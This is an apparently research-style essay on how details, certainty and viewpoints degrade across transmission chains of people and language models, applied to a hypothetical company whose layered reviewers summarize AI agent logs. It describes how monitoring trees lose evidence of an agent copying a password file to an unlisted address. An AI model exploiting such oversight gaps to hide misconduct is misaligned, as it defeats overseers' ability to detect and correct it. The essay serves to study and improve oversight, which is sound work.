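Some of the surviving details changed meaning. Ghafouri and Ferrara print one of the relayed articles in full, and it warns of "potential budget overruns of up to 40%". In the original, 40% was the overrun on a parks project in 2019, which the councilman had cited as a warning. The relayed article also says that the library project starts in January 2024, although the original says only "January". Searching for "40%" and "January" would miss both changes. Ghafouri and Ferrara describe the process as compression, in which the model deletes information without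 replacing it, but in this example the model also distorted one detail and invented another.

Whether a detail survives also depends on what else is in the text. In another study, Ghafouri and Ferrara relayed four strong and four weak arguments from two policy debates, first alone and then together with the three others from the same debate, and measured how many of each argument's key phrases were left. An environmental argument for denser housing kept 34% of its phrases alone and 14% when relayed with the others. The share fell from 38% to 15% for the argument that a controversial speaker could harm a university's reputation, but rose from 18% to 27% for the free-speech argument for hosting the speaker. On average, relaying the arguments together lowered the share kept by 15 percentage points for weak arguments and 3 for strong ones, though with only eight arguments this difference could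 be due to chance. It fits the worry that striking material crowds out other details when reviewers merge reports.

All these results come from one model and one instruction. The model was told to give the important parts, but not what they were important for. Other models or instructions might preserve more. The company's reviewers might lose more, because they shorten their material tenfold at every node, whereas the library article shrank to about a quarter of its length over 100 steps.

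### What human readers noticed

Ghafouri and Ferrara also recruited about 200 people online for each type of text. Some read the original, and others read a version that had gone through the 100 steps and the recovery step. Readers of the original library article answered an average of 3.24 of four factual questions correctly, compared with 1.69 for readers of the relayed version.

Nearly all of this drop came from two questions about details that were no longer in the relayed article, the new jobs and the councilman. Only 2% and 1% of its readers answered these correctly. On the questions about the cost and the level of public support, 78% and 88% answered correctly. Their average of 83% on those two questions is close to the 81% that readers of the original scored overall, so both groups seem to have remembered what they read about equally well.

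Readers of the relayed article also seem to have noticed that something was missing. They rated it 2.86 out of 7 for containing enough information to form an opinion, compared with 3.49 for the original. Support for the project was about the same for both versions.

The finding that relayed text is more credible comes from two other texts, both about artificial sweeteners and weight. One was full of hedges and the other was absurdly certain. Relaying raised the credibility of the hedged text from 3.78 to 4.42 out of 7, and that of the certain text from 3.42 to 4.31. The originals were such odd pieces of writing that almost any plain rewording might have scored higher. (The hedged one called sweeteners "vague alternatives to sugar".)

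But relaying the hedged text changed its claims as well as its wording. The relayed version cited "recent research" and stated that people typically make up for the saved calories by eating more later in the day. The original mentioned only "scattered observations" and the possibility that preferences might shift elsewhere. Readers trusted the relayed version more, and without the original they could not tell that a model had added the research.

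The relayed text about the controversial speaker still named all four considerations but no longer explained any of them. Evaluators gave it 4.46 out of 7 for presenting both sides fairly, compared with 6.46 for the original. Evaluators may therefore notice when a report lacks explanation, but invented support in a fluent report is harder to detect.

### Why later steps cannot restore a lost detail

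A theorem from information theory, the data processing inequality, sets a limit on every chain of this kind. Suppose that a second report depends on the source only through a first report. The second report then cannot contain more information about the source than the first one does. If X is the source, Y the first report and Z the second, then

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

where I stands for mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another.

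The agent in passage 437 might send a password file to an unlisted address, or it might send the canteen menu. If both cases are reported as "one file went to an unlisted address", the next reviewer has the same words to work with, and even a more careful reviewer or a stronger model could not tell the two logs apart. The reviewer might guess that the file contained passwords, but would make that guess just as often when it was the menu.

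Later steps can still make the remaining information clearer or easier to use. They can also recover lost details if they return to the source, because the inequality no longer applies once a reviewer reopens passage 437 or receives a separate report on it. The model that Hernández-Gutiérrez and colleagues tested could fix mistakes while merging because it still had access to the original puzzle.

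The recovery step in Ghafouri and Ferrara's study changed the average number of surviving details by only 0.1. The instruction didn't ask the model to restore lost details, but asking would not have helped. The model had no access to the original article, so it could only have made up a figure for the number of new jobs. Sibilsky and colleagues didn't count chance matches as recovery when they scored their marble runs. If one child swapped a yellow block for a red one and the next child happened to use yellow again, they still counted the color as lost.

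The inequality does not specify how much is lost at each step, so we have to assume a figure for the company's tree. We use the earlier case, in which each of the four reviewers on the route from passage 437 keeps the unusual event with probability 0.8, so it reaches the verdict 41% of the time. That 0.8 is between the constant per-step rates that would produce the final marble-run results over six steps, about 0.67 for colors and 0.93 for shapes. The table shows where the event gets lost.

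| Node on the route | Chance that its report mentions the event | Chance that the event disappears here |
|---|---|---|
| Leaf (depth 3) | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Depth 2 | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| Depth 1 | 0.51 | 0.13 |
| Root (depth 0) | 0.41 | 0.10 |

Even if the company put a perfect reviewer at the root, the probability would rise only from 0.41 to 0.51, because almost half the time the event is already missing from the reports that reach the root. A perfect reviewer at the leaf where the event appears would help just as much, but there are 1,000 leaves and the company doesn't know which one that is.

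At these rates, a clean verdict is weak evidence that nothing happened. If the company initially put the chance of such an event at 10%, and its reviewers never raised false alarms, a clean verdict should lower that estimate only to about 6%.

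## Why reports move toward what reviewers expect

When a detail drops out of a report, the next reader relies partly on expectation to work out what the remaining words probably mean. Meylan and colleagues give an example from speech. A listener hears someone say "I bought a bear" or "I bought a pear" at the farmers' market, and the sound fits "bear" slightly better. Before hearing the word, the listener would have given "pear" a 90% chance and "bear" 10%. Bayes' rule multiplies each expectation by how well the sound fits that word, then rescales the results so they add up to 1. If the fit is 1 for "bear" and 0.8 for "pear", the products are 0.10 and 0.72, so the listener should be 88% confident that the word was "pear".

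A prior is the probability a reader assigns to a claim before seeing the evidence, and a posterior is the probability after updating on it. A single reader who uses a sensible prior will make fewer mistakes. In a chain, though, the source supplies evidence only once, at the start, while every reader applies the prior again.

### Convergence to the prior

In iterated learning, each learner learns from what the previous learner produced, as children learn a language from adults who learned it the same way. Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, worked out where this process ends. In their model, a learner sees some data, uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each hypothesis, picks one, and produces data from it for the next learner. They first assumed that learners sample from the posterior, so a learner who gives a hypothesis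 a 30% chance picks it 30% of the time. In experiments, people often do choose hypotheses roughly in proportion to their probability.

The probability that a learner picks hypothesis i when the previous learner held hypothesis j is

q(i | j) = Σ P(i | d) × P(d | j)

where the sum runs over all the data d that the previous learner might have produced. Now suppose that the previous learner's hypothesis already follows the prior. Each possible d then has its overall probability P(d), and the next learner picks hypothesis i with probability

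Σ P(i | d) × P(d) = Σ P(d | i) × P(i) = P(i)

The first step is Bayes' rule, and the second holds because the probabilities of all possible data under one hypothesis add up to 1. So if one learner's hypotheses are distributed according to the prior, the next learner's are too. In most chains, the prior is the only distribution with this property, and the chain approaches it whatever data the first learner is given.

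The proof requires all learners to share the same prior and to know how likely each hypothesis is to produce each kind of data. The chain must also be able to move from any hypothesis to any other. If the data always identified the hypothesis perfectly, the first learner's hypothesis would last forever. Under the proof's conditions, a chain can drift all the way to the prior even if no one forgets anything and every learner reasons correctly from the data they receive.

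Giving each learner more data slows this process but doesn't change where it ends. In simulations by Griffiths and Kalish, learners who saw more examples kept the same artificial language for longer, but over thousands of steps each language still appeared about as often as the prior predicted. The company's log passes through only four nodes on its way to the verdict, so how fast the process moves matters more to the company than where it ends.

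### An incident on one night

Suppose that the company's reviewers expect an incident on 5% of nights. A reviewer writes "odd" with probability 0.9 if they believe there was an incident and 0.1 if they believe there was none, and otherwise writes "normal". Over 1,000 nights, the next reviewer would expect 50 incidents, 45 of them reported as "odd", and 95 "odd" reports from the 950 quiet nights. They would therefore infer a 32% chance of an incident from an "odd" report (45 of 140) and a 0.6% chance from a "normal" one (5 of 860).

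If the first reviewer is certain that there was an incident, the next one infers an incident with probability 0.9 × 0.321 + 0.1 × 0.006, or 0.290. The same calculation for a quiet night gives 0.037. Together these figures make up the transition matrix, which lists the probability of every possible change in one handoff:

| Previous reviewer believes | Next reviewer infers an incident | Next reviewer infers no incident |
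|---|---|---|
| Incident | 0.290 | 0.710 |
| No incident | 0.037 | 0.963 |

Applying the matrix repeatedly gives the probability that a reviewer further along the chain infers an incident:

| Handoffs | After an incident | After a quiet night |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 1 | 29% | 3.7% |
| 2 | 11% | 4.7% |
| 3 | 6.5% | 4.9% |
| 4 | 5.4% | 5.0% |

With each handoff, the remaining distance to 5% shrinks to about a quarter of what it was. After three handoffs, the last reviewer's conclusion contains almost no information about what happened that night.

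The totals would still look right. If 50 of 1,000 nights had incidents, the chains would report about 50 incidents after three handoffs, but only about three of them would be on the right nights. If the true number were 200, the chains would report about 52. A company that judged its reviewers by whether their totals seemed plausible would find nothing wrong. A local check would also find nothing wrong, because a reviewer who reads "odd" and concludes that nothing happened is right 68% of the time, given what reviewers expect.

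Clearer reports help a lot in short chains. If only 1% of reports used the wrong word, reviewers would still infer a real incident 58% of the time after three handoffs, but only 7% of the time after 20. Copying would help too. If the second and third reviewers passed on the first report's exact word instead of their own conclusion, the last reviewer would infer a real incident 29% of the time, because the prior would be applied only once. The figure would be the same for a longer chain of copying.

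### Choosing the most probable answer

Reviewers might instead always choose the hypothesis with the highest posterior probability, which is probably closer to what a person or model does when asked for a plain verdict. In the example, an incident has only a 32% chance even after an "odd" report, so every reviewer concludes that nothing happened. Evidence of a real incident is therefore lost at the first handoff, and later reviewers cannot recover it.

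Griffiths and Kalish show that, with two hypotheses, reports move toward what reviewers expect whenever they are wrong more often than reviewers expect the unusual event. Here, reports are wrong 10% of the time and reviewers expect an incident on 5% of nights. If reports were wrong only 4% of the time, an "odd" report would make an incident 56% likely, and reviewers would believe every report they read. A real incident would still be reported after three handoffs 89% of the time. But quiet nights would be misreported as incidents as easily as the reverse, so very long chains would report an incident on half of all nights, whether reviewers expected incidents on 5% of nights or on 30%.

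With more than two hypotheses, choosing the most probable one can exaggerate the prior. Griffiths and Kalish simulated learners with 260 possible languages. In the four regular languages, each part of a word stood for one part of its meaning, and these four shared half the prior probability. In one version of the simulation, learners who saw one or two examples ended up using only the regular languages. The other 256 began to appear when learners saw three. A reviewer with little evidence may likewise report the usual explanation every time, even if they think it is right only half the time.

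### What happens in chains of people

The theory is easiest to test where researchers already know what people expect. People learn a relationship between two quantities most easily when it is a rising straight line. In one experiment, 288 students learned how the length of one bar related to the height of another, and each student's test answers became the next student's training examples. Eight chains of nine students started from each of four patterns: a rising line, a falling line, a U-shaped curve and random pairs. Of the 32 chains, 28 ended with a rising line, three ended with a falling line, and one never settled. *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs* compares this result with what happens when AI models repeatedly turn pictures into text and back.

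A bias too small to see in one person can still determine the final result of a chain. Reali and Griffiths (2009), in *The evolution of frequency distributions*, studied regularization, the replacement of irregular or unusual features by more regular or expected ones. Their participants learned names for objects that had more than one name, and each participant's answers were then taught to the next. The first generation showed no clear preference for using one name consistently, but a very clear preference emerged after a few generations.

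Their model explains why. Suppose a learner hears a name x times out of N and estimates its share as

(x + a/2) / (N + a)

where a describes the learner's prior. A low value means that the learner expects one name to be used almost all the time, and a = 2 means that the learner considers every possible share equally likely. If the name comes up 7 times out of 10, a learner with a = 0.2 estimates its share at 70%, and a learner with a = 2 at 67%. An experimenter could hardly tell these two learners apart. Yet after ten generations of the first kind of learner, most chains use one name almost exclusively. The company could similarly test its reviewers one at a time, find no bias worth worrying about, and still get verdicts that mostly reflect what the reviewers expected.

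Putting something into words may also make it more regular. Kumar, Marjieh and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing Abstraction in Humans and Large Language Models Using Multimodal Serial Reproduction*, asked 348 people to pass patterns of red and white squares on a seven-by-seven grid along chains. In 100 chains, each person saw a pattern for five seconds and then redrew it. In another 100, one person described the pattern and the next drew it from the description. The chains that used descriptions ended with simpler patterns on average, and the most common patterns had easy names, such as checkerboards and stripes. The effect was smaller for the language model GPT-4, whose patterns were easy to put into words either way. If prose reports work like this, an event with no familiar name is at particular risk of being reported as one that has a familiar name.

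#### Stereotypes from balanced material

In the experiments described so far, people had no strong views about the material. *Many Mickles Make a Muckle* (Dallimore, Smith and colleagues, 2024) tested whether gender stereotypes would appear in descriptions that began without any. Participants studied 16 faces, eight female and eight male. At the start, each face came with two stereotypically feminine traits, two stereotypically masculine traits and two neutral ones. After three rounds of study, participants picked six traits for each face from a list of 48, and their choices became the next person's study material. They did not know they were in a chain, so they had no audience to please. Each experiment had 16 chains of four people.

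The first experiment gave the people in the pictures neutral team names. The second and third used names that suggested stereotypically feminine or masculine work, such as "community outreach team" and "mobility analyst team". The table shows the share of chosen traits that fitted or contradicted the stereotype for each face's gender.

| Team names | Fitting traits, first to fourth person | Contradicting traits, first to fourth person |
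|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 31% to 39% | 36% to 36% |
| Feminine | 36% to 41% | 34% to 29% |
| Masculine | 36% to 44% | 32% to 27% |

The neutral version supports the theory only weakly. Fitting traits became more common, but by the end they were not significantly more common than contradicting ones. They were significantly more common in the other two experiments, and the effect was weaker in a fourth, where all the faces were of one gender. The context that suggested a stereotype seems to have strengthened the effect, although the team names gave no information about any individual. A heading such as "routine maintenance" on a batch of reports might affect the company's reviewers similarly.

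#### Alarm that outlasts its reasons

The tone of a message can also grow stronger while most of its facts disappear. *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains* (Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier, 2015) studied conversations about triclosan, a controversial antibacterial chemical. In each of 15 chains, the first person spent 18 minutes reading six news articles with differing views of triclosan, then discussed it freely with the second person. The second person then discussed it with the third, and so on for up to ten people.

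The researchers identified 61 pieces of information in the conversations. In a typical chain, the first speaker mentioned 30 of them. Thirteen reached the next conversation and three reached the last one, all distorted. Speakers added seven new pieces, two of which survived to the end. Across all chains, losses were heaviest in the first two positions and then settled at about 20% per step, the same rate assumed earlier for the company's reviewers.

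Positive statements about triclosan disappeared faster than negative ones. According to curves that Moussaïd and colleagues fitted to the data, the tenth speaker made about 11% as many positive statements as the first, but 24% as many negative ones. Speakers who considered triclosan more dangerous tended to drop more of the positive statements, though the correlation was weak (0.25). Listeners' own views of the danger also moved toward the message they heard (correlation 0.55).

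The participants were probably worried from the start. Only one had any prior knowledge of triclosan, so the researchers asked about chemicals in food and cosmetics in general, and the average rating was about 0.65 on a scale from 0 (not dangerous at all) to 1. The growing alarm fits the idea that messages move toward what people expect. But when Moussaïd and colleagues simulated chains of like-minded people, views often became more extreme than they began, even if the original message was neutral. In these simulations, an alarming message also makes the listener more worried, and the listener then passes on a more alarming message. Learners in Griffiths and Kalish's model, by contrast, have a fixed prior, which a chain of samplers approaches but does not pass.

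### Attractors in language models

A language model also has tendencies that show up when its output becomes its next input. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (Perez, Kovač and colleagues, 2024) measured them in six models of the time, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 3. Each model ran five 50-step chains from each of 20 human-written texts, under one of three instructions: rephrase the text without changing its meaning, take inspiration from it, or continue it. The researchers tracked the texts' toxicity, positivity, reading difficulty and length.

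They called the point toward which a property moves an attractor. To find it, they fitted a straight line that predicts a property's final value from its initial value:

final = I + s × initial

If s is between −1 and 1, repeating the process brings any text closer to I / (1 − s), which is the attractor's position. Its strength is 1 − |s|, so at a strength of 1 the starting text makes no difference. The incident example has the same form, with an attractor at 5% and a strength of 0.75 per handoff. Perez and colleagues preferred this description because it doesn't assume that language models have priors in the sense people do.

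They found an attractor for every combination of model, instruction and property. That alone is fairly weak evidence, since random changes on a scale with fixed ends can also produce a slope below 1. The differences in strength are more informative. Toxicity had the strongest attractor, close to zero, as one would expect from models trained to avoid toxic language. Attractors were stronger when the instruction was to continue the text than when it was to take inspiration from it, and weakest when it was to rephrase it. A reviewer who merges ten reports has more freedom than one who rephrases a single report, so the pull on the company's reports may be closer to the pull in the continuation and inspiration tasks.

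As with the document edits, a short test could rank models wrongly. When the models were told to take inspiration, Mistral 7B's texts were less toxic than Llama 3 8B's after one step, but by the ninth step Llama's were much less toxic.

#### One level of certainty

Ghafouri and Ferrara tested whether relayed texts converge on one level of certainty. They wrote ten texts on artificial sweeteners, from extremely hedged to extremely assertive, and relayed each in the same way as the library article. The originals scored between 2.4 and 7.2 on a ten-point scale of assertiveness. By the end, all ten averages were close to 4.4, and 98.5% of the variance between them had disappeared. The more assertive half of the texts still averaged slightly higher than the more hedged half, at 4.54 compared with 4.29.

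Texts moved toward the middle from both directions. The two most hedged versions gained an average of 1.70 points, and the three most assertive lost an average of 2.27. Ghafouri and Ferrara suggest that the model penalizes overconfidence more than excessive caution. A simpler explanation is that the assertive texts started further from the attractor, since 7.2 is 2.8 points above it and 2.4 is only 2.0 below.

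After many such handoffs, the wording would no longer show how sure the original reviewer was, which an evaluator needs to know. "The agent may have copied a file" and "the agent definitely copied a password file" would both end up sounding moderately confident, so the first could cause a false alarm and the second might no longer seem urgent. The ten texts covered only one topic, and the chains were much longer than the company's, so the results do not show how much certainty would change over four nodes.

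#### Three viewpoints reduced to one

In another study, Ghafouri and Ferrara relayed a balanced text about how organizations should handle personal data. It presented three viewpoints, which stressed the benefits of wide access, the risk of misuse, and public trust. It also said that every approach involved trade-offs. After 100 steps, an average of 0.91 of the three viewpoints survived, and only 59% of the texts still acknowledged trade-offs. Most of the loss came in the first 20 steps. The researchers counted a viewpoint as present if the text contained at least two of its keywords, so they may have missed viewpoints that survived in other words.

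Frameworks also replaced sentences about what different people believed, adding lists of factors or principles that were not in the original. If two of the company's reviewers thought a file transfer was authorized and a third did not, a report changed in this way might list authorization as one of several "key considerations" without mentioning the disagreement.

A language model rated how far each text had turned into a framework, from 1 (only viewpoints) to 5 (only a framework). The average rose from 1.33 to 3.29, but the final texts were sharply split. Their standard deviation was 1.88, almost the largest possible for that average. If the ratings were whole numbers, more than 80% of the final texts must have received a 1 or a 5. The original form seems to have survived in many chains and disappeared entirely in others. Ghafouri and Ferrara also report little advocacy in the texts, with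 an average score of 1.88 out of 5. However, the standard deviation was 1.46, so some texts must have scored above 4.

### Bias and noise

The split between chains is an example of noise, which is variation between chains that start from the same source. Bias is the difference between the source and the average of all the chains. Suppose that the company ran k independent chains on the same source and averaged their results. The expected squared error of that average would be

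bias² + σ² / k

where σ is the standard deviation of the results of individual chains. Running more chains makes the second term smaller and leaves the first unchanged.

Ghafouri and Ferrara's ten texts on sweeteners show how little averaging several chains can help. The two most hedged versions ended 1.70 points too high on average, and the reported final scores imply that σ was about 0.56. A single chain would therefore be off by about 1.79 points, and the average of 100 chains by about 1.70. Adding more chains would locate the attractor more precisely but would not remove the remaining error.

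Averaging works much better for the learners who hear a name 7 times out of 10 and expect one name to dominate. A single chain of these learners usually ends near 0 or 10, which badly misrepresents the source. But the learners favor neither name in advance, so the errors go in both directions and largely cancel out. After ten generations, the average over many chains would still be about 6.6 out of 10.

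The triclosan conversations contained both kinds of error. Different chains came to focus on different subjects, such as breastfeeding, environmental damage and protests by Greenpeace. In the first conversations, an average of 53% of the information in one chain was missing from another, and by the tenth position this had risen to 87%. Pooling the last conversations from all 15 chains would therefore recover many facts that any single chain had lost. The pooled account would probably still be more alarming than the original articles, because most chains had become more alarming.

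After three handoffs, almost all the error about whether there was an incident on one night is bias. Reviewers at the end of many chains would infer an incident 6.5% of the time if there had been one and 4.9% of the time if there had not, so a majority vote would almost certainly clear the agent in both cases. Someone who knew the transition matrix exactly could tell the two cases apart by counting how many reviewers inferred an incident, but would need more than 2,000 independent chains for each night to be right 95% of the time.

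## How far retelling resembles review

Critics of transmission chains object that people rarely learn something once, from one person, with no other information. In *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs*, Derex, Edmiston and colleagues (2024) agree but defend the design because a simple chain lets experimenters isolate the effect of one variable and then add complications one at a time. The company's tree has several such complications. Its reviewers have the text in front of them, follow instructions, merge ten reports at once, and could in principle go back to the log.

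### Remembering and reading

*From Storytelling to Facebook* (Acerbi, 2022) compared retelling a story with passing it on unchanged. Each of three short stories had two versions that differed in one detail. The detail was neutral in one version and, depending on the story, negative, threatening or disgusting in the other. In the first experiment, 1,080 people formed 360 chains of three. Each person read a story, moved to a new screen and rewrote it as if for a friend. In the second, 1,200 people read the stories and said only whether they would share them online.

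People who retold the negative and threatening versions kept more of the story than people who retold the neutral ones. The disgusting detail made no significant difference. When people only had to decide whether to share, they favored the negative version but not the threatening one. Acerbi suggests such preferences may be stronger when people have to remember and reproduce a story. The evidence is limited, since there was one story of each kind and nobody actually shared anything.

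If Acerbi is right, written reports could both help and hurt the company's reviews. Reviewers who can reread a report should forget less. But a copied password file is a threat, and it may lose the advantage threats have from being easier to remember.

Language models in retelling experiments don't have to remember the text, because it stays in their context. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2026), a critique of research that uses language models to simulate human societies, counts this as a flaw, since people who pass on a rumour do more than reword a text in front of them. But it is an advantage for studying oversight, because reviewers also work from a text in front of them. In this respect the experiments resemble review more closely than they resemble gossip.

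### Instructions to be accurate

The PIMMUR researchers also repeated an earlier experiment in which 15 copies of GPT-3.5 relayed a message. They ran 100 chains under each of three instructions: relay the message as accurately as possible, just relay it, or relay it as inaccurately as possible. Similarity in meaning to the original fell significantly faster without the accuracy instruction. The difference was apparently about 0.011 per step, which would total 0.16 over the chain. The researchers conclude that the earlier experiment's high accuracy came from its instruction to be accurate. This is a problem for anyone studying rumours, but the company can give its reviewers the same instruction.

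Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, found that stricter instructions also help in translation. They had models with seven to nine billion parameters translate short English texts into another language and back, up to 100 times. In the original version of one text, which went through Thai, a lorry driver was fined after his load of slabs fell off and wrecked a car. After ten rounds a bus had been fined instead, and after 50 the bus was receiving compensation. In a test on 30 news articles, Llama 3.1 8B preserved more of the original when told not to add, omit or change any details than when simply asked for a translation.

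Lowering the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, also helped. At a temperature near zero, accuracy fell slightly in the first two rounds and then held steady, presumably because the model had reached a wording that stayed the same when translated out and back. At a temperature of 1, accuracy kept falling.

A capable model with strict instructions can pass on a message and lose almost nothing. *Faithful, Not Corrective* (Zeng, 2026) passed work briefs through six handoffs. Each brief contained twelve invented facts, such as names, deadlines and prohibitions, and each model saw only the previous message and had to reissue the complete brief. DeepSeek-V4-flash kept at least 97.3% of the facts in all five formats tested. When told to convey every fact and keep names and numbers word for word, it kept 100%. A much smaller model, Qwen2.5 1.5B, kept 82% under the same instructions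 and 61% in its worst format.

Ghafouri and Ferrara's chains had already lost most of their percentages, quotations and hedges by the sixth step, so chain length can't explain the contrast with Zeng's results. The studies used different models, but they also set different tasks, since Ghafouri and Ferrara asked for the important parts and Zeng asked for everything.

The company can't ask for everything, because its reviewers have to cut 1,000 words to 100. Zeng attributes the heavy losses in other studies to weak models or to steps that transform the content. Merely assessing the content did little harm. When DeepSeek first had to name the most urgent item, its recall after six handoffs changed by less than two percentage points.

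Compression is a more likely cause of loss. In *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026), agents worked out rules on their own and passed them to other agents. All six models tested lost something, and most of the loss came from compressing the material repeatedly rather than once. A detail in the company's log goes through four rounds of compression.

Reviewers may also weaken a conclusion while keeping its topic. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) tested this with safety blockers, which are established reasons for an agent not to take an action. Agents recognized the blockers when they had the full context, but a handoff could weaken the blockers even though the notes still mentioned the subject. Instructing reviewers to cover every topic would not prevent this.

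Accurate relaying also preserves mistakes. In chains of the smaller model, Zeng replaced one name with a wrong one after the third handoff. The wrong name survived to the sixth handoff in 83–100% of chains, depending on the format, about as often as the right name did in unaltered chains. The error had no detectable effect on the other eleven facts.

### Ten reports instead of one

Derex and colleagues cite a study in which people who learned once from each of two others passed material on better than people who learned twice from the same person. This is limited evidence for trees, even though every merge in a tree has several inputs. Two accounts of the same material can fill each other's gaps, but the company's ten reports cover ten different passages, so including more of one mostly leaves less room for the others.

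Handing work to someone else has another drawback that doesn't show up in the text. Derex and colleagues had 570 students play a computer game in which they combined resources into tools and used the tools to build totem poles. Some students played in chains of four, where each played for 25 minutes and inherited the previous player's record of successful recipes. Others played four 25-minute sessions alone and kept their own record between sessions.

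The solo players ended with reliably higher scores. In the fourth session they needed an average of 3.2 minutes to rebuild what they had inherited, while the players in chains needed 8.7 minutes even though they had fewer items to rebuild. The solo players had practice, and they could remember failed attempts that the record left out. Similarly, a reviewer who has read the log will understand a report on it better than one who hasn't, even if the report is perfect.

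However, students who played for 50 minutes without a break tried 16% fewer combinations in the second half. Fatigue would presumably be much worse in a 70-hour review.

### People and copies of one model

The proof that chains converge to the prior assumes that every learner has the same prior. This is only roughly true of a group of people, but almost exactly true of copies of one model with the same instructions. In this respect, the theory fits a tree of language models better than it fits the human experiments used to test it.

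A shared prior matters more when reviewers reconstruct than when they copy. Copying errors are random and tend to cancel out over many chains, but reviewers who reconstruct fill in what seems likely, and others with the same expectations will fill in the same thing.

Strachan, Curioni and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the relative contributions of copying and reconstruction processes*, found a way to tell copying from reconstruction. A musician recorded a 12-note drum melody as practice, then as a performance for an audience, then as a demonstration for learners. In the performance, he kept the practice tempo but exaggerated the rhythm. In the demonstration, he played more slowly and lengthened the pauses. Thirty-two people with no musical training watched the practice version twice, then learned the melody from one of the other two recordings until they had played the right notes ten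 times in a row.

People who learned from the demonstration copied its slow tempo. But both groups played a rhythm closer to the practice version than to the recording they had learned from. They seem to have recognized the exaggerated rhythm as the musician's addition and removed it. So the same person can copy one feature of a recording while reconstructing another.

In this experiment, reconstruction brought people back toward the original, which they had seen. A reviewer who has never seen passage 437 can only reconstruct what such passages usually contain. The experiment covered a single handoff, and the result for rhythm was only just significant (p = 0.038), so it is weak evidence about how often either process occurs in longer chains.

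Using different models in one chain doesn't seem to help much. When Mohamed and colleagues randomly assigned each translation to Llama or Mistral 7B, chains through Thai lost accuracy almost as fast as with Mistral alone and nearly twice as fast as with Llama alone. In chains through French, the mixture did slightly worse than either model alone. Different models might still be useful in parallel, with each reading the same passage.

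### Four handoffs or a hundred

The company's tree has too few levels for its reports to drift as far as they would in a 100-step chain. But having few levels protects the reports less than one might expect, because chains often lose the most information in the first steps.

In Mohamed and colleagues' most complicated chains, each round took a text through two or four other languages before it returned to English, so ten rounds meant 30 to 50 translations. According to a language model that checked the claims in the text, the original supported only 5–8% of them after ten rounds and 4% after 100, so nearly all the damage occurred in the first tenth of the chain. In Zeng's experiment, DeepSeek lost little of the brief, and most of that loss occurred when it first put the brief into the required format. Human chains are often as short as the company's route, and Acerbi describes three people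 as standard.

The demands of each step may matter more than the number of steps. With Llama, news articles translated through Thai lost accuracy more than four times as fast as those translated through French. When Zeng's smaller model had to fit the brief into a form with fixed headings, it lost 20% of the facts at the first handoff but only about 5 percentage points more over the next five. A standard form might therefore help the company's upper levels, provided that it included a heading for unlisted addresses.

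### Going back to the source

Academic citation is a natural example of a chain in which people can reopen the source. Chen, Teplitskiy and Jurgens (2025), in *The Noisy Path from Source to Citation*, matched about 50,000 pairs of papers from the same year and field that cited the same claim. One paper in each pair also cited an intermediary, a third paper that had cited the original. A model scored how closely each citing sentence matched the original claim, from 1 (a different claim) to 5 (the same claim). Papers that also cited an intermediary scored 0.06 lower on average, and they tended to be less faithful to the original when the intermediary was less faithful to it.

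A gap of 0.06 is tiny. Most authors may check the original, or many in the comparison group may also have relied on intermediaries without citing them. Chen and colleagues mention an estimate, based on how misprints spread in physics, that authors copy 70–90% of their references from other papers' lists. They also found that citations of freely available papers were more faithful, which fits the idea that people check sources more often when checking is easy, but those papers may differ in other ways too.

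Even a well-known source can go unchecked. By 2017, more than 600 publications had cited a short 1980 letter about opioid addiction in hospital patients, many as evidence that opioids were safe to prescribe. Fewer than 20% of the publications mentioned that the patients were in hospital.

The earlier example of an incident on one night shows how much reopening the source could be worth. After an "odd" report, a reviewer puts the chance of an incident at 32%, and after a "normal" one at 0.6%. Suppose that each night's record is 1,000 words long and takes about four minutes to read. Reopening it is worthwhile if

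P(incident) × L > C

where C is the time it takes and L is the cost of missing an incident, measured in the same units. After an "odd" report, this holds if a missed incident is worth more than 13 minutes of work. After a "normal" report, it has to be worth about 12 hours.

Suppose reviewers reopen the record after every "odd" report and never after a "normal" one, and that the record always shows whether there was a real incident. After three handoffs, they would recognize a real incident 76% of the time, compared with 6.5% without access to the record. They would reread the record for about 14% of the nights at each handoff. Nearly all the incidents they still missed would have been reported as normal at some point, so the next reviewer would not have reopened the record.

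### What should carry over, and a direct test

The uneven loss of details is the finding most likely to apply to oversight. It appears in people and in language models, with and without reliance on memory, and often within a few handoffs. The limit on restoring lost details applies to any reviewer who sees only the reports. The survival rates are much less likely to apply, since Zeng's results show how much they depend on the model and the instructions. It is also unclear whether alarm would grow as it did in the triclosan conversations, where people spoke freely and from memory.

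None of these experiments combines tenfold compression, merging and a source that reviewers can reopen at a cost. In a direct test, researchers would plant incidents in realistic logs and ask reviewers for a verdict. Some reviewers would have no access to the log, some could reopen it freely, and others would lose part of their bonus for correct verdicts each time they reopened it.

Only four reviewers handle any one incident, so the experimenters could write the nine neighboring reports for each merge in advance instead of staffing the whole tree. They would need about 105 incidents per condition, or 420 reviewers, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 41% to 60% in the share of incidents that reach the verdict, at the 5% significance level. Some logs should contain no incident, to measure false alarms. Repeating the experiment with copies of one model would show whether people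 and models lose the same incidents. The experimenters should also record how often reviewers reopen the log when the report they receive looks normal.

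## Combining partial answers and grading them locally

In 2021, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI ran an early large trial of decomposed oversight, in which they trained the language model GPT-3 to summarize whole books, mostly novels. The trial combined repeated compression, merging, and graders who had not read the source. The researchers wanted a task that people are slow to check. The labelers they paid to write and judge summaries took more than 12 hours on average to read a book and over an hour to summarize it. That is more than 50 times as long as they needed for a single subtask.

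### A tree for a novel

The training books averaged more than 100,000 words, but the model could read only 2,048 tokens at a time. A fixed program cut each book into about 200 passages of roughly 600 tokens. The model summarized each passage in at most 128 tokens, then merged the summaries in groups of 10 to 13, and kept merging until one summary remained. Most trees had four levels, like the company's, and most steps shortened the text by a factor of five to ten. The model also saw earlier summaries from the same level, so its summary of pages 5 and 6 could build on those of pages 1 to 4.

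Labelers first wrote example summaries for the model to imitate, then compared pairs of summaries the model had written for the same node. Wu and colleagues trained a reward model on these comparisons to score summaries, then used the scores to improve the summarizing model through reinforcement learning, or trial and error.

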